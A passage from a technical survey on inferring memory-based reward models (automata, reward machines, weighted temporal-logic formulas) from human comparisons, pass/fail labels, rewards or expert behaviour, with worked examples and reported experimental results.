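| *k* with $\varepsilon$ | *t* (low) would have to join *kt* (high) | Reject |
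| *t* with $\varepsilon$ | No conflict | Keep |
| *kk* with $\varepsilon$ and *t* | *t* (low) would have to join *kkt* (high) | Reject |
| *kk* with *k* | *kt* joins *kkt*, and both are high | Keep |
| *kt* with any earlier state | The ranks differ | Reject |

Three states remain: "no key", "has key" and "at treasure with key". The transitions are also correct.

Without the comparison of *kt* and *kkt*, the sequence *kkt* disappears from the tree. Nothing then prevents *kk* from merging with $\varepsilon$ and *t*, so the algorithm keeps that merge. In the resulting automaton, a second visit to the key's position takes the key away. This automaton fits all four remaining answers and has three states, like the correct one, so a preference for small automata would not have prevented the mistake.

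A missing "equal" answer can also prevent a correct merge. Suppose the evaluator compared *kkt* with *t* instead of with *kt*, and preferred *kkt*. Both *kt* and *kkt* now beat *t*, but no answer compares them with each other, so the algorithm gives them separate ranks. It can no longer merge *kk* with *k*, and it ends up with five states and two successes that it treats as incomparable. The data would be even worse if evaluators had to choose a winner every time, because without "equal" answers every sequence has its own rank and no two ranked states can merge.

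### Characteristic samples

Rahmani and Fu call a set of comparisons characteristic if it contains enough information to prevent such mistakes. The definition refers to the true automaton in its smallest form, and to the shortest sequence that reaches each of its states. It has four conditions:

- Each of these shortest sequences, followed by any single event, is the beginning of some sequence in the data. This ensures that every transition appears in the prefix tree.
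- If a shortest sequence and one of these one-event extensions lead to different states, the data reveal the difference. Some continuation, added to both, gives two sequences that the answers show to be unequal.
- Every state is the end of some sequence in the data.
- The answers, with chaining, give the correct relation between any two sequences in the data.

If all four conditions hold, the algorithm always recovers the true automaton, apart from the names of its states. The running time is $O(m^3|\Sigma|^2+|S|^3)$, where $m$ is the total length of the sequences, $|\Sigma|$ the number of events and $|S|$ the number of comparisons. This polynomial running time does not contradict the hardness result, which covers all datasets, including those that violate the conditions.

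In the key example, leaving out the comparison of *kt* and *kkt* violates the condition on revealing differences. The sequences $\varepsilon$ and *kk* lead to different states, but the difference only appears after another *t*, and *kkt* is no longer in the data. Even the full set of five answers is not characteristic, because *k* and *t* also lead to different states and nobody judged *tt*. The algorithm succeeded anyway because it happened to try the correct merge for *t* first. An answer that *tt* and *t* are equal would reveal the difference between *k* and *t*.

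In practice, nobody can check the conditions without knowing the true automaton, but they are still useful for planning a study. A designer who suspects a particular automaton can work out which sequences the conditions would require for it and include them before the evaluators start.

### How much data the garden robot needed

Rahmani and Fu tested the algorithm on the garden robot with answers generated from the true automaton. They drew random event sequences, three events long on average, and compared each sequence with a third or a half of the others. The table shows how many of ten samples were characteristic and how many led to the correct automaton.

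| Sequences | Characteristic, a third compared | Correct, a third compared | Characteristic, half compared | Correct, half compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 700 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The comparisons far outnumber the sequences. Comparing each of 200 sequences with half of the others takes about 10,000 comparisons, even counting each pair only once. Comparing each of 700 sequences with a third of the others takes over 80,000. Few projects could collect that many human answers for one small task. The computation took at most 40 seconds on average.

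With a third of the pairs compared and at least 300 sequences, every sample that was not characteristic violated the condition on relations between sequences. These samples contained the right sequences but too few connections between them, probably because some groups of sequences with the same outcome were small. For example, the outcome "only tulips" includes only runs of tulip visits, and a random sample contains few of these. If there are four, and each pair has a one-in-three chance of being compared, the "equal" answers connect all four only 28 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in two, this rises to 59 per cent.

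Comparing random pairs is therefore wasteful. If evaluators compared every sequence with the same four reference sequences, one for each outcome, every sequence would have an "equal" answer that connects it to its group. For 200 sequences, this takes about 800 comparisons instead of 10,000. The designer would have to guess the possible outcomes in advance, but could include a few extra reference sequences, each adding only about 200 comparisons.

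### What one wrong answer does

Rahmani and Fu do not consider mistakes by the evaluator. As with REMAP, one mistake can rule out every automaton. If the evaluator in the key example also calls *kkt* and *t* equal, the answers imply that *kt* is both equal to *t* and better than *t*.

Other mistakes can be fitted, but only by a larger automaton. Suppose the evaluator overlooks the key in a long clip and calls *kkkt* and *t* equal. No automaton with three states can fit this answer along with the original five. The merging algorithm finds one with four states, in which the agent loses the key on its third visit to the key's position. This automaton encodes the mistake as a rule of the task, and the mistake can't be detected from the fit because every answer fits perfectly.

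Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, describe the same two problems for machines inferred from noisy rewards: either no machine fits, or the machine grows to accommodate the noise. In their solution, each transition of the machine outputs a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. A machine fits if every observed reward $r$ lies within a known distance $\epsilon_c$ of the mean output $o$ of its transition:

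$$|r-o|\le\epsilon_c.$$

A constraint solver looks for the smallest machine that fits, and the algorithm then re-estimates the means from the observed rewards. The noise must not hide real differences between rewards. For example, the method cannot reliably distinguish a reward spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 from one spread evenly between 0 and 1, although their means are 0.15 and 0.5.

Corazza and colleagues tested this on a mining task, in which an agent must find equipment, then ore, then the market, and is paid a fluctuating price. With their method, the agent learned to perform the task well, while the exact method of Xu and colleagues kept inferring larger machines until it ran out of time. Averaging the rewards from 20 repeats of the same trajectory also worked, but more slowly. On a farming task, where the same trajectory rarely occurs twice, averaging stalled even when it needed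 only five repeats.

The distance $\epsilon_c$ has no direct equivalent for comparisons, because a wrong answer has no degrees of error. Averaging would require several answers about the same pair of trajectories, which a fixed dataset may not contain.

A limit on the number of mistakes is easier to transfer. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016) uses such a limit to learn automata from accepted and rejected sequences with a SAT solver, which solves constraints on true-or-false variables. An extra variable for each labelled state in the prefix tree records whether its label may be wrong, and at most $K$ labels may be. A 2004 competition on this problem set $K$ at 10 per cent of the training sequences. A MaxSAT solver doesn't need a fixed limit, because it can break some constraints and minimizes the number it breaks. The penalties in Prob-IRM, Parac and colleagues'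 method for unreliable event detectors, serve a similar purpose.

For comparisons, the extra variable would record whether an answer is wrong. This only works if the data are somewhat redundant. In the key example with the mistake about *kkkt*, allowing one wrong answer would not recover the correct automaton, because the solver could instead discard the answer that *kt* is better than *t*. The remaining answers are all "equal", so a single-state automaton fits them. If several independent answers favoured *kt* or *kkt* over the failures, the solver would have to discard more answers to fit a single-state automaton than to remove the actual mistake.

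Nobody appears to have published a test, with comparison data, of stochastic machines or a limit on mistakes. The closest method, from Shah and colleagues, can drop conflicting answers, which would help with the contradiction about *kkt* but not with the mistake about *kkkt*.

### Inferring the machine from rewards

Several methods infer reward machines from other kinds of evidence. Xu and colleagues let an agent explore an environment that gives a reward at every step according to an unknown reward machine. The algorithm keeps a guess of the machine and stores every episode whose rewards differ from the guess's predictions. A SAT solver then searches for a machine that reproduces the stored rewards, first with one state, then with two, and so on, so the first machine it finds has the fewest possible states.

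Because this search becomes slow for large problems, Xu and colleagues also use a version of state merging. It works like Rahmani and Fu's algorithm, but rejects a merge when rewards conflict instead of when ranks conflict. This version runs in polynomial time. It no longer guarantees that the agent eventually learns the best policy, although the agent usually did in the experiments.

Observed rewards contain much more information than comparisons. On the ring, the four rewards of trajectory A show what each of the four beginnings of its event sequence is worth, while a comparison with trajectory B shows only which of the two is better. Rewards also show how much better one outcome is than another. In the garden, an agent might have to choose between a guaranteed middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. It could make that choice from the rewards but not from the ranks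 alone.

The guarantee for the exact search requires long episodes, of at least

$$2^{|S|+1}(n+1)-1$$

steps, where $|S|$ is now the number of environment states and $n$ the number of machine states. For the ring with a two-state machine, this is 95. For an office grid with 108 cells it is more than $10^{32}$, yet Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps there and the agent reached the best policy within 150,000 steps. The bound is therefore no guide to how much data a real problem needs. In their driving task, the inferred machine differed from the true one but agreed with it on every event sequence that the environment allows.

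This approach is only useful if something already pays the rewards, which is seldom true when a team has to ask people for comparisons.

### Inferring the machine from an expert's behaviour

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) infers the reward machine from how an expert acts. It assumes that the expert knows the machine's current state and maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, so every action has a nonzero probability. The algorithm receives these probabilities for each position and each history of events up to a certain length.

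If the expert acts differently in the same position after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. For example, the expert heads for the treasure if it already has the key, and for the key otherwise. A SAT solver finds the smallest machine that sends the histories in each such pair to different states. Standard inverse reinforcement learning then infers the numerical rewards from the expert's behaviour.

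The expert's behaviour reveals the memory more directly than comparisons do. "No key" and "has key" have the same rank, so comparisons can separate them only through sequences that continue to the treasure, while the expert's behaviour separates them immediately. The reward values are less certain, since different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

For an environment with $|S|$ states and a machine with at most $u_{\max}$ states, histories of length $|S|u_{\max}^2$ are always enough to find a machine that explains the expert's behaviour. On a 16-cell grid where the expert patrolled four rooms in order, this bound is 256 events, but histories of six events were enough to recover the machine exactly, apart from the names of its states.

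Behaviour cannot distinguish states in which the expert's actions no longer affect its reward. In one task, a robot stacks blocks in one arrangement and then another while avoiding a third. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every later step whatever it does. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. The expert therefore acts at random in both final states. More than 1,000 machines with up to four states explained this behaviour, and so did a machine with only three. A single comparison between a success and a failure would show that the two outcomes have different ranks.

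All the methods so far need somebody to define the events. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement by adding variables to the SAT problem that assign each environment state to an event, so the solver learns the labelling function and the transitions together. In a warehouse task, the solver identified the pick-up cells, the drop-off cells and the cells to avoid, and grouped all the other cells together.

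The difficulty is the number of histories. In the patrol task, histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs that had to lead to different machine states, and these pairs took up almost 25 gigabytes. The active version starts with short histories and collects many candidate machines that fit. It then looks for pairs of longer histories that lead to the same state in half of the candidates and to different states in the other half. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, this rules out the candidates in which both lead to the same state.

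The patrol task started with 1,152 candidates. The active version used a sample of 200 candidates to choose its queries, and it reached the correct machine in about 97 per cent of 30 trials. Random queries left 378 candidates on average. The active version stored about 292,000 pairs and took half as long as the exhaustive version.

Both papers assume access to the expert's exact action probabilities. Estimates from recorded behaviour would contain errors, and a small error could look like a real difference between two histories. The active version also requires data on how the expert would act after the histories it selects, so it can use a fixed record only if the record contains those histories.

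## Learning a temporal-logic objective from labelled traces and comparisons

Reward machines and preference automata are explicit, but a reader still has to work out the task from a table of transitions. A temporal-logic formula can state the same task in one line. Some formulas also score how well a trajectory performs the task, and that score can be adjusted using comparisons.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the order of events in a trace, which is the sequence of labels from one trajectory. Its formulas combine events with "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$), and with four operators that refer to time:

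- $\mathbf X\varphi$ (next): $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
- $\mathbf F\varphi$ (eventually): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\mathbf G\varphi$ (always): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf U\,\psi$ (until): $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.

In the key example, success means that the agent reaches the key and later the treasure:

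$$\mathbf F(k\wedge\mathbf F t).$$

A stricter designer might also forbid any visit to the treasure before the key:

$$(\neg t\,\mathbf U\,k)\wedge\mathbf F t.$$

On the ring, trajectory A satisfies both formulas and trajectory B satisfies neither. A trajectory that visits the treasure, then the key, then the treasure again satisfies only the first formula.

Every LTL formula over finite traces has an equivalent automaton, but the reverse is not true. A two-state automaton can track whether the agent has visited the key an even number of times, but no LTL formula can express this.

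### Robustness

An LTL formula gives only a pass or a fail. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to real-valued signals such as position and speed. Its basic conditions are inequalities of the form $h(s)\ge 0$, and its operators can have time limits, so $\mathbf F_{[3,5]}$ means "at some step from 3 to 5". Robustness replaces true and false with numbers:

| Part of the formula | Robustness |
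|---|---|
| $h(s)\ge0$ | the value of $h$ at that step |
| not $\varphi$ | minus the robustness of $\varphi$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of the two |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of the two |
| eventually $\varphi$ | the largest value within the time limits |
| always $\varphi$ | the smallest value within the time limits |

A positive result means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative one means that it violates it. Zero leaves the question open.

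Suppose the key and the treasure each have a zone with a radius of 0.5 metres. The agent comes within 0.2 metres of the key's centre and later within 0.4 metres of the treasure's. It gets 0.3 metres inside the key's zone and 0.1 metres inside the treasure's, so the robustness of $\mathbf F(k\wedge\mathbf F t)$ is the smaller of the two, 0.1. If the agent never gets closer to the treasure than 1.5 metres, the robustness is -1.

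Learning such an objective can mean finding any of three things:

- *The formula*: which conditions matter and how the operators combine them.
- *Its numbers*: the thresholds and time limits in a formula of known form. If evaluators accept a trajectory that reaches the treasure at step 5 and reject one that first gets there at step 7, the time limit is 5 or 6.
- *The weights of its parts*: how much each condition or step counts towards the robustness.

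*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) divides the work on STL in control and robotics into methods that fit the numerical parameters of a fixed formula and methods that search for the formula and its parameters together. Pass/fail labels can serve both purposes. Comparisons are useful for learning weights, which the labels cannot determine because all trajectories that satisfy the formula have the same label.

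### The smallest formula that fits the labels

If no trace is in both sets, some formula separates the good traces from the bad ones, because a formula can list the differences between them. A formula that does this is as useless as an automaton with a separate state for every prefix, so Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, look for the smallest formula that fits. They measure size by the number of distinct subformulas, so $\neg t\,\mathbf U\,k$ has size four: $t$, $\neg t$, $k$ and the whole formula.

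For a given size $n$, their algorithm numbers the subformulas so that each one uses only those with lower numbers. It then gives a SAT solver three groups of true-or-false variables:

- which event or operator subformula $i$ has at its top level
- which lower-numbered subformulas it applies to
- whether subformula $i$ holds at step $j$ of each trace.

The constraints enforce the meaning of the operators. For example, if subformula 4 is "next, subformula 2", it must hold at step $j$ exactly when subformula 2 holds at step $j+1$. The whole formula must also hold at the first step of every good trace and fail at the first step of every bad one. If the solver finds no solution, the algorithm increases $n$ by one and tries again, so the first formula it finds has the smallest possible size. Neider and Gavran describe the method for infinite traces that eventually repeat, but it also works for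 finite ones.

The smallest formula that fits the labels can still be wrong. If the only labels are that trajectory A on the ring (*p, k, p, t*) is good and trajectory B (*p, t, p, k*) is bad, the algorithm returns $\mathbf X k$, which means "the key at the second step". Suppose evaluators then accept *p, p, k, p, t* and reject *p, p, t*. This rules out $\mathbf X k$, but $\neg t\,\mathbf U\,k$ still fits all four labels, and it accepts an agent that picks up the key and never goes to the treasure. The intended formula, $\mathbf F(k\wedge\mathbf F t)$, has size five, so the search won't reach it until further labels have ruled out every smaller formula.

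Neider and Gavran tested the algorithm on 192 sets of traces generated from common LTL patterns. It often ran out of time when the traces in a set totalled more than about 2,000 steps. A second version runs the SAT search on small subsets of the traces and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. This version always finished with its default settings, taking 21 seconds on average, but its formulas were about 1.4 times as large.

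Learning a temporal-logic formula from labelled traces is NP-complete even for restricted types of formula. Bathie and colleagues reduce the computation by enumerating all formulas only up to a size of about eight, then combining them with "and" and "or". Their program, Bolt, was more than 100 times faster than earlier tools on 70 per cent of the benchmarks, and its formulas were no larger than theirs in 98 per cent of cases.

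All these searches assume correct labels. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) uses MaxSAT to allow for incorrect labels, and *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) looks for a formula that misclassifies only a small fraction of the traces.

If evaluators are still available, the learner can choose which traces they label. In Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the learner keeps every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far. It repeatedly picks two of these formulas, finds a trace that satisfies only one of them, and asks for its label. For the two versions of the key task, that trace could be *t, k, t*.

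They tested this with a simulated teacher on 36 target formulas. After ten initial traces, the learner needed an average of 6.2 more verdicts to identify the target among up to 5.1 million candidates. When the traces had to be possible in a given environment, the average fell to 2.5. Correct hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup", reduced the number of verdicts by up to 16 per cent. But one wrong verdict would permanently remove the true formula from the candidates.

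### Demonstrations followed by verdicts

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) assigns a probability to each of many candidate formulas instead of choosing one. Each candidate consists of clauses, joined by "and", that state what must always hold, what must eventually happen and which events must happen before others. A person demonstrates the task twice, and the robot then performs it several times and asks for a pass/fail verdict each time.

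A demonstration makes any formula it violates very unlikely. Among the other formulas, each extra clause doubles the likelihood, because a trajectory is less likely to satisfy many clauses by chance. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is learning to set a table. Formula 1 has three clauses: never place the fork, eventually place the bowl, and place the plate before the bowl. Formula 2 leaves out the clause about the plate. Suppose the robot gives them probabilities of 30 and 70 per cent, and someone then demonstrates placing the plate before the bowl. The demonstration satisfies both formulas, but the extra clause doubles the odds of formula 1, raising its probability to 46 per cent.

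The robot next performs the task in the way whose verdict it is least sure of. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both formulas, and placing the fork satisfies neither, so a verdict on either would not help the robot choose between the formulas. Placing only the bowl satisfies formula 2 alone, so the robot expects a pass with a probability of 54 per cent. Whether it passes or fails, the robot will be almost certain which formula is correct.

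In simulations with the same total number of trajectories, this approach came closer to the true formula than learning from demonstrations alone. Learners given only demonstrations tended to become confident in the wrong formula. The paper suggests that several identical demonstrations can make a formula with too many clauses look likely.

In a user study, people used two demonstrations and three verdicts to teach a robot arm to set a table. In the main task, the arm had to place the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order, but could place the fork and knife at any time. The method ranked the true formula as most likely for 14 of the 21 participants, and its top formula was wrong by one clause for another four. Over this task and a second one with six participants, the median similarity to the true formula was 0.83, where 1 means identical clauses.

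Yet every robot set the table correctly in all its test runs, even the robots that ranked a wrong formula first. One reason is that each robot plans to satisfy as many of the likely formulas as it can, so an unnecessary clause makes it less flexible without causing a mistake. A few successful runs are therefore weak evidence that the formula is right. The method also assumes that people's verdicts are never wrong.

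### Weighting the parts of a formula

Ordinary robustness may give the same score to two trajectories that satisfy a formula, even when people clearly prefer one of them. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) gives the example of a signal that should rise above a threshold within five steps. The score is the same whether this happens at step 1 or step 5, even if earlier is better. To break such ties, the paper attaches a positive weight to each part of the formula and to each step within its time limits.

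An example formula from Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, requires a signal $\sigma$ to lie between 0 and 5 at some step from 3 to 5:

$$\mathbf F_{[3,5]}(0\le\sigma\le5).$$

Take the signals $A=[5,6,7,-1,4,2]$ and $B=[5,6,7,-1,2,4]$, with steps numbered from 0. At each step the robustness of the condition is the smaller of $\sigma$ and $5-\sigma$. "Eventually" takes the largest of these values, after multiplying each one by the weight of its step:

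| Signal | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Equal weights | Step 5 counts double | Step 4 counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | -1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Without weights, the signals tie at 2. A weight of 2 on step 5 puts A ahead 4 to 2, and moving that weight to step 4 reverses the order. Learning the weights from comparisons means looking for values that rank as many pairs as possible the way people did.

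Weights are harder to interpret when parts are joined by "and", because the smallest value then decides the result. If each part's value is simply multiplied by its weight, the part with the lower weight decides when a trajectory satisfies two parts equally well, but the part with the higher weight decides when it violates them equally. Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this reversal with a more complicated rule, under which a higher weight shrinks the value of a satisfied part and makes the value of a violated part more negative. The papers by Karagulle and colleagues use simple multiplication, so a larger weight in their formulas does not always mean greater importance.

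### Why a violation never outranks a success

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, wanted cars to adapt to their passengers' tastes without breaking traffic rules. For example, some drivers prefer to roll slowly past a stop sign, and a car should not learn this from them.

Weighted robustness never scores a trajectory that violates the formula above one that satisfies it by some margin, because positive weights cannot change the sign of a score. Multiplying a value by a positive weight keeps its sign, and the sign of the smaller or larger of two values depends only on their signs. Applying this from the basic conditions up to the whole formula shows that its score has the same sign with or without weights. That score is negative for a trajectory that violates the formula and positive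 for one that satisfies it by some margin. If a person prefers the violating trajectory, the method gets that pair wrong and fits as many of the other pairs as it can.

Conditions that require exact equality need special treatment. For example, a full stop requires the speed $v$ to satisfy both $v\ge0$ and $-v\ge0$. The smaller of $v$ and $-v$ is never above 0, so even a perfect stop scores 0, and no weight can change that. Karagulle and colleagues replace the condition with an artificial signal that is $+\infty$ when the car has stopped and $-\infty$ otherwise. The other parts of the formula then determine the ranking among cars that stop.

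The researchers tested the method on two simulated scenes, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, with eight participants for each. Every participant compared 50 pairs of trajectories, all of which obeyed the rules. The researchers fitted a separate set of weights for each person by drawing 1,000 random sets and keeping the best. They used 35 pairs for training and 15 for testing, and repeated this with ten random splits.

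The baselines were a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Both used six features of each trajectory, five from its frequency spectrum and the sixth its ordinary robustness. The table shows the percentage of test pairs each method ordered correctly.

| Scene | Weighted formula | Bradley-Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 77.0 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
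| Pedestrian crossing | 91.4 | 88.4 | 88.7 |

The weighted formula predicted people's choices about as well as the baselines did at the stop sign and slightly better at the crossing. For one participant at the stop sign, the researchers also trained the models on pairs of safe trajectories and tested them on 100 pairs in which one trajectory broke the rule. The weighted formula ranked the safe trajectory higher in all 100 pairs, while Bradley-Terry did so in 40 and the support vector machine in 31.

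The proof guarantees the perfect score, so the other two scores are more informative. Both baselines had the robustness as a feature, but the training data contained no violations to show that its sign mattered. After the researchers added 50 pairs with violations to the training data, Bradley-Terry reached 87 per cent and the support vector machine reached 100 per cent. A team that can simulate realistic violations may therefore get most of the benefit without a formula, but not the guarantee.

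### Searching for the best weights

Random sampling may miss the best weights, especially when a formula has many of them. An exact search is difficult because weights at different levels of a formula are multiplied together. Karagulle and colleagues solved this difficulty in 2025 by changing the problem in two ways.

The first, structural pruning, removes the parts of the calculation that cannot affect a trajectory's score. If the score is positive, any part with a negative or zero value must lose to a positive one somewhere, so its weight is irrelevant. If the score is negative, the parts with positive or zero values drop out instead. In the example with two signals, step 3 has a value of -1 in both, so only two weights remain:

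$$r(A)=\max(w_4,\,2w_5),\qquad r(B)=\max(2w_4,\,w_5).$$

A therefore scores higher than B exactly when $w_5 > w_4$, which is all we can infer about the weights from a preference for A.

The second change is to take logarithms. After pruning, all the values for a trajectory have the same sign, so the logarithm of their size is defined. Products become sums, and with $v_4=\log w_4$ and $v_5=\log w_5$ the score of A becomes

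$$\log r(A)=\max(v_4,\;v_5+\log2).$$

Logarithms preserve the order of positive numbers, so they do not change which value is largest or smallest. For negative scores, the method uses absolute values and swaps maximum and minimum. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables indicate which value is the maximum or minimum at each step and which pairs are ordered correctly. Given enough time, the solver finds weights that correctly order the largest possible number of training pairs.

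The first experiment used a simulated robot that had to visit one of two regions and then a third, while avoiding an unsafe area. The researchers made up preferences for five pairs of trajectories, then reversed one of them, and then all five. The robot took a different path each time. The experiment shows that the method responds to small changes in the preferences, but it does not measure how well the method would predict a person's preferences.

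The second experiment used real Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula used "and" to join five conditions on laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The thresholds were mostly loose, such as lap times of at most 150 seconds, so the margin by which each car met them mattered more than whether it met them. The researchers fitted the weights to the final standings of 2021, 2022 and 2024, and tested them on the 2025 race. With 20 cars, one race gives 190 pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs ordered correctly. The results for random sampling are averages over 1,000 repeats.

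| Formula | Cars | Random sampling, training | Random sampling, test | Integer program, training | Integer program, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five conditions | Finishers only | 86.7 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| All five conditions | All | 81.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Without lap times | Finishers only | 86.7 | 82.5 | 93.9 | 81.7 |
| Without lap times | All | 81.3 | 78.9 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

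The integer program always fitted the training races better than random sampling did, even though the researchers stopped it after four hours, before it could guarantee the best solution. On the test race it did better in only one of the four cases, by 6.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the random sampling results (10.4 points). With all cars included and lap times left out, the integer program's score fell from 90 per cent in training to 65 per cent on the test race.

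This looks like overfitting, which is unsurprising because the full formula has more than 200 weights. Four of its five conditions cover all 53 laps, with a weight for each lap. A better solver does not help much if the formula has too many weights for the data. The standings are also not human judgments, so the experiment does not test whether the method can learn what people want from a race.

### The price of fixing the formula

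In both papers by Karagulle and colleagues, an expert writes the formula and the comparisons only set its weights, so the comparisons cannot correct the formula. Learning only the weights is also why 50 answers per person could be enough, whereas Rahmani and Fu's algorithm, which infers an automaton from comparisons alone, needed thousands for a small garden.

Suppose the designer of the key task forgets the key and writes only $\mathbf F t$. Trajectories A and B on the ring both reach the treasure, so they tie without weights. None of the weights refers to the key, but the fit can still reproduce a preference for A by giving the fourth step, when A reaches the treasure, a larger weight than the second, when B does. The formula then fits the answers perfectly, but an agent trained on it would learn to arrive late instead of fetching the key. Loops that reach the treasure at the same step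 in both clips would expose this mistake.

A formula can also be too strict. If the designer forbids any visit to the treasure before the key, an agent that visits the treasure, then the key, then the treasure again gets a negative score. It ranks below every agent that obeys the formula, even clumsy ones, and even if all the evaluators consider the early visit harmless. The method therefore cannot learn that a rule is wrong, because of the same guarantee that prevents a car from learning rolling stops.

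Some preferences do not fit any choice of weights, even when the formula is right. Robustness depends on a single decisive value, so ten steps at the treasure can score the same as one, although an evaluator who adds up rewards would prefer the ten. Mehdipour and colleagues also define a version of robustness based on averages, which gives credit for satisfying a condition more often, but the exact search relies on maximums and minimums because the logarithm of a sum does not split into simple terms.

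A designer can get a better formula by first choosing it from pass/fail verdicts, then using comparisons among the accepted trajectories only to set the weights. Comparisons can also help check the formula if they include some violations. Participants in the driving study compared only trajectories that obeyed the rules, so their answers could not have revealed a bad rule. If evaluators repeatedly prefer trajectories that violate the same clause, either the clause is wrong or people would like to break a rule that the designer has good reason to keep. The answers would look the same in both cases, so the designer has to decide which it is.

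## Working out what the comparisons identify

More answers would correct some of the mistakes in the earlier examples. With enough comparisons, a formula with 200 weights stops overfitting, and a merging algorithm no longer takes the key away from the agent at random. Other mistakes would remain after any number of answers, because two different rewards can predict the same answers to every question the evaluators receive.

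Knox and colleagues call a model of preferences identifiable if unlimited answers from it are enough to infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) first group all the rewards that would produce the same data, since no method can choose between them without further assumptions. They then check whether the rewards in a group differ in any way that matters for the intended use. Their proofs cover Markov rewards, but much of the reasoning also applies to rewards with memory.

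### From answers to returns

The Bradley-Terry formula can include a scale $\beta$ for the evaluator's noise, which multiplies the difference in returns. A larger $\beta$ describes an evaluator who makes fewer mistakes, and the earlier examples used $\beta=1$. With unlimited answers, the share in favour of $A$ approaches the probability that the formula gives. Solving for the returns gives

$$G(A)-G(B)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}.$$

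If 90 per cent of the answers favour $A$ over $B$ and $\beta$ is 1, the return of $A$ exceeds that of $B$ by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Comparing every other trajectory with one trajectory, directly or through a chain of comparisons, therefore determines all the returns up to a constant added to all of them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this argument for Markov rewards. The argument does not depend on how a trajectory earns its return, so it also holds for history-dependent rewards.

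The constant does not affect the policy, because it raises the value of every policy equally. In the limit, exact ratings like those of Early and colleagues would add only this constant to what the comparisons identify. If $\beta$ is unknown, the returns are also known only up to a common positive factor. This factor matters only if the designer combines the learned reward with something on a fixed scale, such as an energy penalty.

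The chains of comparisons must connect the trajectories that the agent chooses between. If evaluators only compare episodes with the same starting position, each starting position has its own unknown constant, which is harmless because the agent does not choose where it starts. But the agent does choose whether to fetch the key, so if evaluators compared episodes with the key only with each other, and episodes without the key only with each other, no number of answers would show whether the key is worth fetching.

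An evaluator who never makes mistakes reveals less, because the answers fix only the order of the returns. Returns of 0, 1 and 10 for the worst, middle and best outcomes would produce the same answers as returns of 0, 9 and 10. But an agent facing the garden robot's choice between the middle outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst should gamble in the first case and take the middle outcome in the second. Skalse and Abate's theorem on risk-sensitive tasks rules out this ambiguity for Markov rewards under its conditions, but not for rewards with memory.

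Asking an evaluator to compare gambles recovers the missing distances between returns. Suppose the evaluator is indifferent between the middle of three outcomes and a gamble that gives the best outcome with 10 per cent probability and the worst otherwise. The middle return is then a tenth of the way from the worst return to the best. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences over such gambles determine the returns up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor, even without noise.

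Noisy answers reveal the relative sizes of differences in return only if the noise has the assumed distribution. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference rate of 99.75 per cent implies a difference in return six times as large as a rate of 73 per cent does. Under normally distributed errors, it is only about 4.6 times as large. With unlimited data, a wrong assumption could be detected. If trajectory $A$ beats $B$ 73 per cent of the time and $B$ beats $C$ at the same rate, $A$ should beat $C$ 88.1 per cent of the time under Bradley-Terry and 89.1 per cent under normal errors. Detecting this difference in a real project would take thousands of answers about $A$ and $C$.

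Evaluators who may answer "incomparable" could have several objectives in mind. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry formula to such answers, which become more likely as the differences on the separate objectives spread apart. If the number of objectives is known and the pairs are varied enough, unlimited answers determine the total of the objectives but not each objective. With two objectives, such as speed and safety, a designer cannot tell from the answers which is which. With three or more, any rotation that preserves the total fits the answers equally well. The size of the conflict between the objectives also remains unknown. An agent that maximises the total still finds the right policy, but a designer who later wants to give safety more weight might give speed more weight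 by mistake.

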